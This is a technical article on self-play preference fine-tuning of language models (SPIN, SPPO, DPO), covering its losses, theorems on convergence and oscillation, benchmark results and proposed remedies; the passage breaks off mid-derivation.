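# Self-play fine-tuning of language models on preferences and its stability

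## How language models are trained on preferences, and what self-play adds

Self-play fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model that can already follow instructions. It works in rounds, called iterations. The current model writes answers to a set of prompts, training makes the worse answers less probable relative to better ones, and the updated model writes the answers for the next round. Earlier versions of the model serve as the opponent that the new version has to beat. One family of methods always treats answers from an existing dataset as better than the model's own. The other uses a separate preference model, or judge, to compare the model's answers with one another. Developers of both kinds of method report clear gains in the first iterations. Later iterations have been less dependable, and much of the research since 2024 has tried to find out why.

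### The model as a policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Researchers call the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already uses the term for a language model that starts as a copy of an existing one and is then adjusted to human judgements through training.

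The usual first step after general pre-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Annotators or a stronger model supply good answers, and training makes those answers more probable by minimising

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution the example answers come from. Up to a constant, this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the data and the model. For two distributions $p$ and $q$,

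$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right],$$

which is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. The order matters, because the average runs only over answers drawn from $p$. When $p$ is the model in training and $q$ a fixed reference policy, the name is reverse KL, and it is large if the model often gives answers that the reference policy almost never would. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers, and it is large if the model has dropped things that the reference policy does.

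Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model only good answers, never its own mistakes, and its gains eventually stop. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, found that with more SFT on the same data, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores stopped improving or got worse.

### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one or put a number on it. A preference pair records such a judgement: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The standard way to learn from pairs assumes that each answer has a single hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952:

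$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Chess ratings use the same idea. A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding an output layer that yields one number, and they train it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs.

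With a reward model in hand, the obvious next move is to train the policy for the highest possible score. That goes wrong, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training comparisons. Under enough pressure the policy drifts to answers that score well for bad reasons, great length being the familiar one, and the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better. The name for this is over-optimisation. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), countered it with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Such a penalty gives the standard objective:

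$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the SFT model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty: it keeps the answers varied, whereas maximising the score alone would make the model settle on a single high-scoring answer.

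Reinforcement learning can maximise this objective, with a good deal of machinery. But the objective also has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on it. Define

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x).$$

For a single prompt, substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r is the optimum. It is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled according to its score. If one answer scores one point above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

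The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. DPO gets round it by solving the formula for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it:

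$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The scaled log-ratio $s_\theta$ between the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference serves as the score and is called the implicit reward. Training pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly.

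This loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can improve while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a self-play run of the first family. The margin between the dataset's answers and the model's own grew, while the implicit reward of the dataset's answers fell.

### What a single score cannot express

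Bradley-Terry rules out cycles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's score is higher than C's, so C cannot usually beat A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats this as the decisive drawback of such models, since real preferences may well contain cycles. Researchers have disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences since at least the psychologist Amos Tversky's work in 1969. A population can have them even when no individual does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three types of people, in equal numbers, judge three answers. Type 1 always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 always prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and type 3 always prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each type is indifferent on every other pair. Averaged over everyone, answer 2 beats answer 1, answer 1 beats answer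 3, and answer 3 beats answer 2, each two times in three.

If type 1 becomes slightly rarer, the fitted scores put answer 1 slightly ahead, and a policy trained only to maximise the score gives answer 1 every time. If type 1 becomes slightly more common, the policy gives answer 2 every time. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the scores with a preference model, which takes both answers as input and outputs the probability that the first is better, so it can represent a cycle. They then train towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each answer about a third of the time, and a small change in the mix of people changes it only slightly.

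How often this matters in practice is less clear. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that cycles are very likely under one mathematical model of how preferences arise, but the proof doesn't show how often people's judgements of chatbot answers form such cycles.

### From board games to open-ended answers

Self-play began with games. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned by playing itself in the 1950s, and TD-Gammon did the same for backgammon in the 1990s. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play without any human games, and its successor AlphaZero added chess and shogi. Chen and colleagues say this work inspired SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which they believe is the first use of self-play to improve a large language model. The opponent improves along with the learner, so its answers stay useful for training without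 the need to hire an expert.

The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rule exists for a poem or a piece of travel advice. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, surveyed self-play studies with language models and found most of them in domains where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. In many of those systems, one role, the Challenger, writes problems and another, the Solver, works on them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes this design in general form. Open-ended prompts need a substitute for the rules, either a dataset of trusted answers or a judge.

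Tsai and colleagues list several known biases in judges, which can favour an answer for its position in the comparison, its length, or its similarity to the judge's own text. Yu and colleagues tested nine judge models on 150 comparisons, 50 each with misleading length, formatting or tone. Without a written rubric, GPT-4o-Mini chose correctly in 24% of the length cases and GPT-5.1 in 62%, compared with about 50% for random choice. A rubric raised these figures to 66% and 78%. The samples are small, but the rubric helped every judge on every type of case, which suggests that much of the error came from surface features. A self-play run uses its judge many thousands of times, so the effects of a consistent bias accumulate.

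### One prompt through each family

Chen and colleagues illustrate SPIN with a prompt that asks which form of transport is most popular among commuters in Southampton. The dataset's answer disclaims current data, names buses as historically the most popular, and mentions trains and taxis. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. The current model answers the prompt. At iteration 0 its answer was that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures that it had probably made up.
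2. The dataset's answer becomes $y_w$ and the model's answer becomes $y_l$. Nobody compares them.
3. Training minimises a loss of the DPO form over 50,000 such pairs, with the current model, and not the original one, as the reference policy.
4. The updated model becomes the next opponent. Its answer at iteration 1 contained no percentages. It disclaimed up-to-date statistics and named buses, trains and ferries, followed by cycling, walking, cars and taxis.

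The new answer is closer to the dataset's in manner and content, but it may not be more accurate. The first answer put cars on top and the dataset put buses on top, and no step of the procedure checks which is right. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) analyses this family of methods as adversarial imitation learning, in which a learner tries to produce behaviour that a second player cannot tell from an expert's. The description fits, and it implies that the model can at best match the dataset, a limit Chen and colleagues acknowledge. That limit is not strictly human performance, because the UltraChat dialogues used in SPIN and several of its successors came from OpenAI's Turbo models, although papers on these methods refer to human answers.

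Methods in the second family would start from the same prompt but ignore the dataset's answer. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), in which the current model writes five answers to each prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates the probability that one answer beats another for each pair, and averaging these probabilities gives each answer a win rate against the model's own output. If, to continue the example with invented numbers, a cautious answer about buses and trains wins 70% of the time on average and an answer full of percentages wins 30%, training raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, relative to the previous iterate. The probability of an answer that wins exactly 50% of the time should stay the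 same. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues trained on only the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five answers, and used a different third of about 60,000 prompts in each of three iterations.

No dataset limits the result here. But if PairRM gives higher scores to answers with confident percentages, the model will produce more of them, and nothing else in the loop corrects this. Some methods combine features of both families. In the practical form of direct Nash optimisation, which Tsai and colleagues re-implemented, an answer from a stronger model is added to the candidates and the judge rates them all, so the model's own answer can be rated above the stronger model's.

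### Four benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Results are given as a raw win rate and a length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of ten. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of comparison as AlpacaEval on 500 harder user queries. The Open LLM Leaderboard averages scores on six tests with known answers, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (knowledge across many subjects), so it needs no judge.

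### What "unstable" means

Authors in this field complain of instability often, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Instability most often means that scores fall after a peak or swing from one iteration to the next. Chen and colleagues' results show neither. Their model's leaderboard average rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with a smaller gain at each iteration. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, did report unstable performance. They also noticed that the official SPIN code draws the opponent's answers from an even mix of the last two iterates, while the published algorithm uses only the last. Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on Mistral-7B for the SPACE paper. The average over ten tasks began at 48.42 and went to 48.51, 47.82, 49.33, 48.61 and 48.57 over five iterations. Changes of about a point are weak evidence of instability,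 but the GSM8K score went from 37.68 to 38.29, 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70, and those swings are too large to be chance on a test of more than a thousand problems. These results still call for caution, because Wang and colleagues were presenting a rival method and started from a base model, while Chen and colleagues started from one that had already gone through SFT.

In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the term "unstable optimization" for a problem with SPIN's loss itself. Once the model's answers match the dataset's, the loss no longer depends on the policy, so any policy minimises it.

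In the second family, the typical problem is a score that rises only because answers get longer. Wu and colleagues ran an iterative version of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. Between the first and second iterations, its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.77% to 23.38%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 23.78% to 21.08% and the average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,660 characters. PairRM still rated each IPO iterate above the one before, so the problem was not visible in the training signal. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers, which would make this a case of over-optimisation. Repeated rounds make it worse, as Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSPO*, because many self-play methods tie each iterate only to the previous one. Over several iterations, the policy can move far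 from the starting model, to outputs on which the judge is unreliable.

In a third sense, which comes from game theory, training is unstable if the iterates cycle. In the three-answer population, a policy that always gives answer 1 loses to one that always gives answer 2, which loses to one that always gives answer 3, which loses to the first. Each new policy beats its predecessor two times in three, but the sequence returns to where it started. The classical guarantees for such games cover only the average of all the iterates. To use that average, a developer has to store and run every past model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) calls prohibitive for language models. Researchers are therefore interested in guarantees of last-iterate convergence, which apply to the final model itself. Even a guaranteed improvement over the previous iterate applies only to the training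 preferences and, as Tsai and colleagues note, does not mean that benchmark scores rise at every iteration.

Finally, a model can lose variety, so that it gives nearly the same answer to a prompt every time. Tang and colleagues track this with self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's answers overlap in wording. A benchmark that takes one answer per prompt will not detect the loss. The loss directly harms self-play because the model's samples are the next round's training data. If all five answers to the Southampton question are near-copies, each wins about half its comparisons, and the judge's verdicts provide almost no information about how to update the model.

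## Theory of training a model to prefer human answers to its own

Chen and colleagues derived SPIN's DPO-like loss from a two-player game, and their theorems about where training ends depend on that derivation. Let $p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of the dataset's answers, $\pi_t$ the model at the start of a round, and $\pi_{t+1}$ the model at the end.

### Two players and one loss

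The current model $\pi_t$ is the opponent. It writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt, and the dataset supplies an answer $y$. The main player is a scoring function $f(x,y)$ that should be high for answers from the dataset and low for generated ones. It therefore needs a large gap $f(x,y) - f(x,y')$, and Chen and colleagues train it with a loss $\ell$ that falls as the gap grows:

$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big].$$

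Then the opponent moves. It looks for a new policy whose answers score as highly as possible, with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the current one:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

This is the standard objective for training against a reward model, with $f_{t+1}$ as the reward and the previous iterate as the reference policy. The solution has the same form as before:

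$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

So far the method needs two networks, a scorer and a policy. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) work this way: a discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones, and a generator learns to fool it. Chen and colleagues remove the separate scorer by restricting which scores they allow. Every score must have the form $f(x,y) = \lambda \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_t(y \mid x)\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the same language model with parameters $\theta$. Putting this into the solution gives $\hat\pi = \pi_\theta$. Training the scorer has already produced the opponent's best reply, so the second step needs no work of its own, and one loss remains:

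$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}) = -\log \sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) describes a toolkit for aligning language models and implements SPIN with this loss. The toolkit freezes the reference policy during each round and copies the trained weights into it at the end.

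In DPO, $\sigma$ of the score gap is the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other, whereas in SPIN it is the estimated probability that $y$, and not $y'$, came from the dataset. SPIN therefore needs no Bradley-Terry assumption about preferences, and its derivation also works with other losses, such as the hinge or exponential loss.

### Why the loss is logistic

The simplest choice would be the linear loss $\ell(z) = -z$, which just maximises the average gap. A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The dataset gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current model gives each half the time. Most terms of the linear loss then cancel and leave

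$$-0.3\,\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)}.$$

The linear loss has no lower limit. Training can reduce it indefinitely by making B rarer, even though B makes up a fifth of the dataset. Chen and colleagues reject the linear loss because it is unbounded and continued training sends the score of the opponent's answers towards minus infinity. The logistic loss never falls below zero and flattens out as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so training changes the scores less once they are well separated.

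*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves that SPIN with a linear loss has the same expected gradient as SFT if the model generates new answers before every gradient step. The term for the generated answers contains the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y')$ over the model's own output, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The generated answers therefore have no effect on average, and the expected update comes entirely from the dataset's answers. But SPIN generates answers only once per round, so they go out of date as the model changes. This is why training with the linear loss in the example diverges instead of settling at 80% and 20%.

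Part of this also holds for the logistic loss. At the start of a round $\pi_\theta = \pi_t$, so every gap is zero, and the slope of the logistic loss at zero is $-1/2$. The expected gradient is then $\lambda/2$ times the SFT gradient. The first step of every SPIN round is therefore, on average, an SFT step, and the two methods begin to differ only as the policy moves away from its opponent.

### Where training can stop

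Theorem 5.2 in the SPIN paper gives the condition for training to come to rest. It assumes that $\ell$ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces $p_{\text{data}}$ exactly. Under these assumptions:

- If $\pi_t = p_{\text{data}}$, the current parameters are a global minimum of the loss for every $\lambda$.
- If $\pi_t \neq p_{\text{data}}$, there is some $\lambda$ for which they are not.

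The proof is short. When the model matches the data, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so a gap of $z$ is as likely as a gap of $-z$. Convexity gives $\tfrac12\big(\ell(z) + \ell(-z)\big) \ge \ell(0)$, and the current parameters already achieve $\ell(0)$. When the model does not match the data, Chen and colleagues look at the loss of a policy equal to $p_{\text{data}}$ and treat it as a function of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ it equals $\ell(0)$, and its slope there is

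$$\ell'(0)\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})\big] < 0.$$

For a small enough $\lambda$, then, the data distribution has a lower loss than the current model, and training has somewhere to go.

The theorem identifies the only point where training can stop for every $\lambda$, but it does not show that training reaches that point. A process can have a fixed point and repeatedly overshoot it, as SPIN's own exact update does for some values of $\lambda$. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore overstate the result when they write in *IRIS* that this fixed-point property "guarantees convergence in principle", though they add that the training signal weakens as the model nears the data.

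### The exact update

Theorem 5.4 covers the logistic loss. It assumes that each round reaches the global minimum and that the model can represent the resulting distribution. The new model is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x) \left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Training raises the probability of answers that are more common in the dataset than in the model's outputs, relative to answers that are less common in the dataset than in the model's outputs, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the change.

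The two-answer example shows where the formula comes from. The dataset supplies A and the model supplies B with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the reverse happens with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. Given an unlabeled pair with one A and one B, the odds that A is the dataset's answer are therefore 4 to 1. The logistic loss is lowest when the score gap equals the logarithm of those odds, $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The gap is $\lambda$ times the change in the model's log-odds of A against B, so those log-odds have to change by $1.39/\lambda$.

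With $\lambda = 1$, the model goes from 50% to 80% in one round and stays there. With $\lambda = 2$, the first round covers half the distance to 80% in log-odds, which brings the model to 66.7%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first round covers twice the distance, and the model reaches 94.1%. A is then too common, so the next update moves the model back by twice its distance from 80%, to 50%. The model then alternates between 94.1% and 50% forever.

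The general rule takes two lines. Let $d_t = \log\big(\pi_t(A)/\pi_t(B)\big)$ be the model's log-odds and $d^*$ the dataset's. Writing the update for A and for B, taking logarithms and subtracting removes the normalising constant:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \frac{d^* - d_t}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{t+1} - d^* = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right)(d_t - d^*).$$

Each round multiplies the error by $1 - 1/\lambda$. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which requires $\lambda > 0.5$. The same argument applies to every pair of answers when a prompt has more than two. The table gives the model's probability of A after each exact round, starting from 50% with a target of 80%.

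| $\lambda$ | Error multiplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 56.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 69.4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.7% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 78.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 86.4% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 94.1% | 50.0% | 94.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.4 | −1.5 | 97.0% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 0.4% |

This rule is calculated from Theorem 5.4 and does not appear in the SPIN paper. Chen and colleagues observe that a smaller $\lambda$ produces a larger change, and they recommend raising $\lambda$ near the end of training for stability. But they also interpret the theorem as confirmation that the process naturally converges to the data, which is true for exact updates only when $\lambda$ is above 0.5.

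*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* contains a published result of the same kind. It proves that under the exact update

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right) \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_t) \qquad \text{for } \lambda \ge 1.$$

The bound is conservative. At $\lambda = 2$ it guarantees that the divergence at least halves, while in the example the divergence falls from 0.193 to 0.044 in the first round. The lemma does not cover values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 1, where exact updates overshoot but still converge.

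### How far real runs are from the exact update

Chen and colleagues used a $\lambda$ below 0.5 for most of their training. According to their appendix, where the parameter appears as $\beta$, they set it to 0.1, a value taken from an existing training recipe, and raised it to 5.0 for the last of the four iterations. At 0.1 the error multiplier is $-9$. In the example, one exact round would raise the odds of A to about a million to one, and the next would cut its probability to less than one in $10^{48}$. The final round at 5.0 would remove a fifth of the remaining error.

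Nothing like this happened, since the model's benchmark average rose at every iteration. The runs must have stopped far short of the exact minimum, which is unsurprising given the training settings. Each iteration made two passes over the data at a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, reduced to $10^{-7}$ for the last two iterations. With 50,000 pairs and 64 examples per step, the first iteration took about 1,560 small steps. In the theory, only $\lambda$ limits how far the model can move in one iteration, but in practice much of the limit comes from the learning rate and the number of steps.

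A more basic obstacle to reaching the minimum is limited training data. The theorems use averages over all the answers that the dataset's source and the model might give, while a real training set has one dataset answer and usually one or two generated answers per prompt. A flexible enough model can keep lowering the logistic loss on such a set by widening every gap, so the loss never reaches a minimum. The method therefore works partly because of small steps and early stopping, which the theorems do not include.

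From the second iteration on, the published experiments also depart from the theory by mixing the answers of the last two iterates. If $q_t$ is an even mixture of the two, the same derivation gives an update with $q_t$ instead of $\pi_t$ in the denominator. The model can then move away from the target after reaching it. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the first round ends at 80%, but the next opponent mixes the 50% and 80% models and so gives A 65% of the time. The dataset still gives A more often than this opponent, so the update raises the model to 89.6%. Later rounds bring it back towards 80%.

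The threshold of 0.5 is therefore a poor guide to setting $\lambda$ in a real run. A round can still move the model too far, however, and the next round then pushes it back. This overshooting could make a model's scores swing from one iteration to the next, but benchmark scores alone cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require measuring how the probabilities of particular answers changed from round to round.

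### The same target as supervised fine-tuning

SFT has the same target as SPIN. Its loss equals the divergence in the lemma above up to a constant, so an exact SPIN round with $\lambda \ge 1$ lowers the SFT loss. In theory, then, SPIN is an indirect way of doing SFT. Yet Chen and colleagues found that SPIN improved a model when further SFT on the same data did not. The explanation must be something the theorems leave out, such as limited data or incomplete optimisation.

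Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) offer one possible explanation in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial that rederives SPIN's loss. SFT trains the model to continue text that an expert wrote, but when the model generates, it has to continue its own text. An early mistake can lead it into situations that the training data never covered, and errors then compound. In an older result on imitation learning, the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length. Methods that learn a reward and train on the model's own output should be less prone to this problem.

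The argument is plausible, but the same tutorial cites a newer analysis in which the guarantees for exactly minimising the SFT loss do not worsen with length. Exact minimisation is impossible for neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining optimisation error affects performance. So it is still unclear whether compounding errors explain SPIN's advantage.

### Self-play as adversarial imitation

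The game between scorer and policy resembles an older problem in robotics and control, where a learner has recordings of an expert but no reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the expert's behaviour optimal and trains a policy on it. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) had already pointed out that SPIN coincides with a method of this kind, in which the reward stays implicit in the policy. Zeng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a formulation that alternates between training a reward to score demonstrations above generated answers and training the policy on that reward. Replacing the reward with the log-ratio gives a loss of the same form as SPIN's. Their version ties the policy to a fixed reference model, whereas SPIN updates the reference every round.

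*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* develops the connection furthest. It writes self-play fine-tuning as

$$\max_r \min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[g\big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{data}}}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]\big) - \psi(r)\Big],$$

where the reward player $r$ tries to separate the dataset's answers from the model's and the policy $\pi$ tries to close the gap. The function $g$ never decreases, and $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward. Together they determine which distance between model and data the game minimises. With $g(z) = z$ and a hard limit on the size of the reward, the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of answers. The paper identifies this case with linear SPIN. Logistic SPIN corresponds to the KL divergence by way of the lemma above, and a penalty on the squared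 reward leads to a chi-squared divergence, on which the paper builds its own objective.

The total-variation interpretation of linear SPIN does not contradict the proof that linear SPIN is the same as SFT, which minimises a KL divergence, because the two results concern different procedures. The interpretation requires a limit on the reward, and the proof requires fresh samples at every step. SPIN as published has neither, and with a linear loss it would diverge as in the example.

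The main theorem of the paper concerns the duality gap, which is the total amount that the two players could still gain if each changed its strategy while the other stayed put. A gap of zero means equilibrium: no permitted reward can separate the model from the data. After $K$ rounds the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(D + B)\,R_{\max}^2}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the limit on the reward, $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the data to any policy in the class, and $B$ is a similar measure for the rewards. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

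This guarantee applies to an idealized version of SPIN. It assumes that the model class contains the data distribution, that the permitted rewards include the true one, and that every step is exact, with no error from a finite sample. The theorem also uses $g(z) = z$ instead of the published method's logistic function, and it adds a penalty for changing the reward abruptly between rounds, which SPIN lacks.

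The most important condition is the limit on the reward, $R_{\max}$. SPIN's reward is an unbounded log-ratio of probabilities, so $R_{\max}$ can be arbitrarily large and the theorem gives no useful bound for SPIN. The paper uses this to argue for objectives that keep the reward bounded. Even with a bounded reward, the guarantee applies to the average of the policies from all $K$ rounds, while developers use the last one. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the model class may not contain the target. Experiments in this family also run for only a few rounds, too few for a bound that shrinks with $\sqrt{K}$ to be very informative.

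### The ceiling

Under either derivation, the target is the dataset's own distribution, including its mistakes, so training can make a model worse if it starts out better than the data. Suppose that A is the correct answer in the example and B is wrong. A model that gives A 95% of the time is already better than the dataset, but one exact round with $\lambda = 1$ takes it back to 80%, because the method makes B more likely whenever the dataset gives B more often than the model does.

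The same problem arises with individual pairs. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* notes that for many prompts the dataset's answer may be no better than the model's, or worse in some respects, but SPIN still counts it as the winner. Such pairs should become more common as the model improves. The implicit reward can then overfit to incidental differences between the two answers.

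As in the Southampton example, an answer can also take on the dataset's manner without becoming more reliable. Another of Chen and colleagues' prompts is about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of its neighbours. The dataset's answer disclaims access to current data and refers the user to official statistics. After the third round of training, the model's answer also began with a disclaimer about recent data, but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed 2019 report.

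The ceiling applies to the point where training would settle, and the model can exceed it before then. In the example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the model gives A 94.1% of the time after one round, so it is right more often than the dataset. The method does not preserve such gains, and the next exact round reverses this one. Stopping early could keep it, but the developer would need an outside measure of quality to know when to stop.

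Chen and colleagues suggest getting past the limit with a target distribution that changes during training. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* concludes more generally that self-play of this kind cannot improve a model indefinitely. As evidence, it reports a six-round run of its own method on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the average score over four benchmarks rose at first and levelled off after the third round. The plateau is consistent with a ceiling, but it does not show that the model had matched the data, because a training signal that faded before that point would produce the same curve.

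## Theoretical explanations of instability and the objectives meant to cure it

Most proposed repairs to SPIN assume that the fault lies in its loss or its choice of opponent. Researchers have blamed a training signal that fades, rewards that disagree with the model's own probabilities, rewards with no upper or lower limit, and an opponent that changes too abruptly, and they have proposed a new objective for each. The two-answer example, in which the dataset gives A 80% of the time and the starting model gives A and B equally often, can be used to check what these objectives do. The figures for it below are calculated from the published losses and do not appear in the papers.

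### Does the loss go flat?

Wang and colleagues use the vanishing-gap argument to motivate both SPACE and T-SPIN, the method of *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (both NeurIPS 2025). SPIN's loss is a function $\ell$ of the gap between two rewards, one for the dataset's answer $y$ and one for the generated answer $y'$. If the model becomes so good that $y' = y$, the gap is zero whatever the parameters are, and the logistic loss equals $\ell(0) = \log 2$ for every policy. Every policy is then optimal, so the loss does not hold the model at its current one.

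This is correct for a pair of identical strings. But a model that has learned the dataset's distribution does not reproduce the dataset's answer to each prompt. It draws its own answer from the same distribution, and two independent draws of more than a few words almost always differ. The gap $g$ then depends on the parameters. Because $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, $g$ has an average of zero, and Jensen's inequality for convex functions gives

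$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(g)] \;\ge\; \ell(\mathbb{E}[g]) = \ell(0).$$

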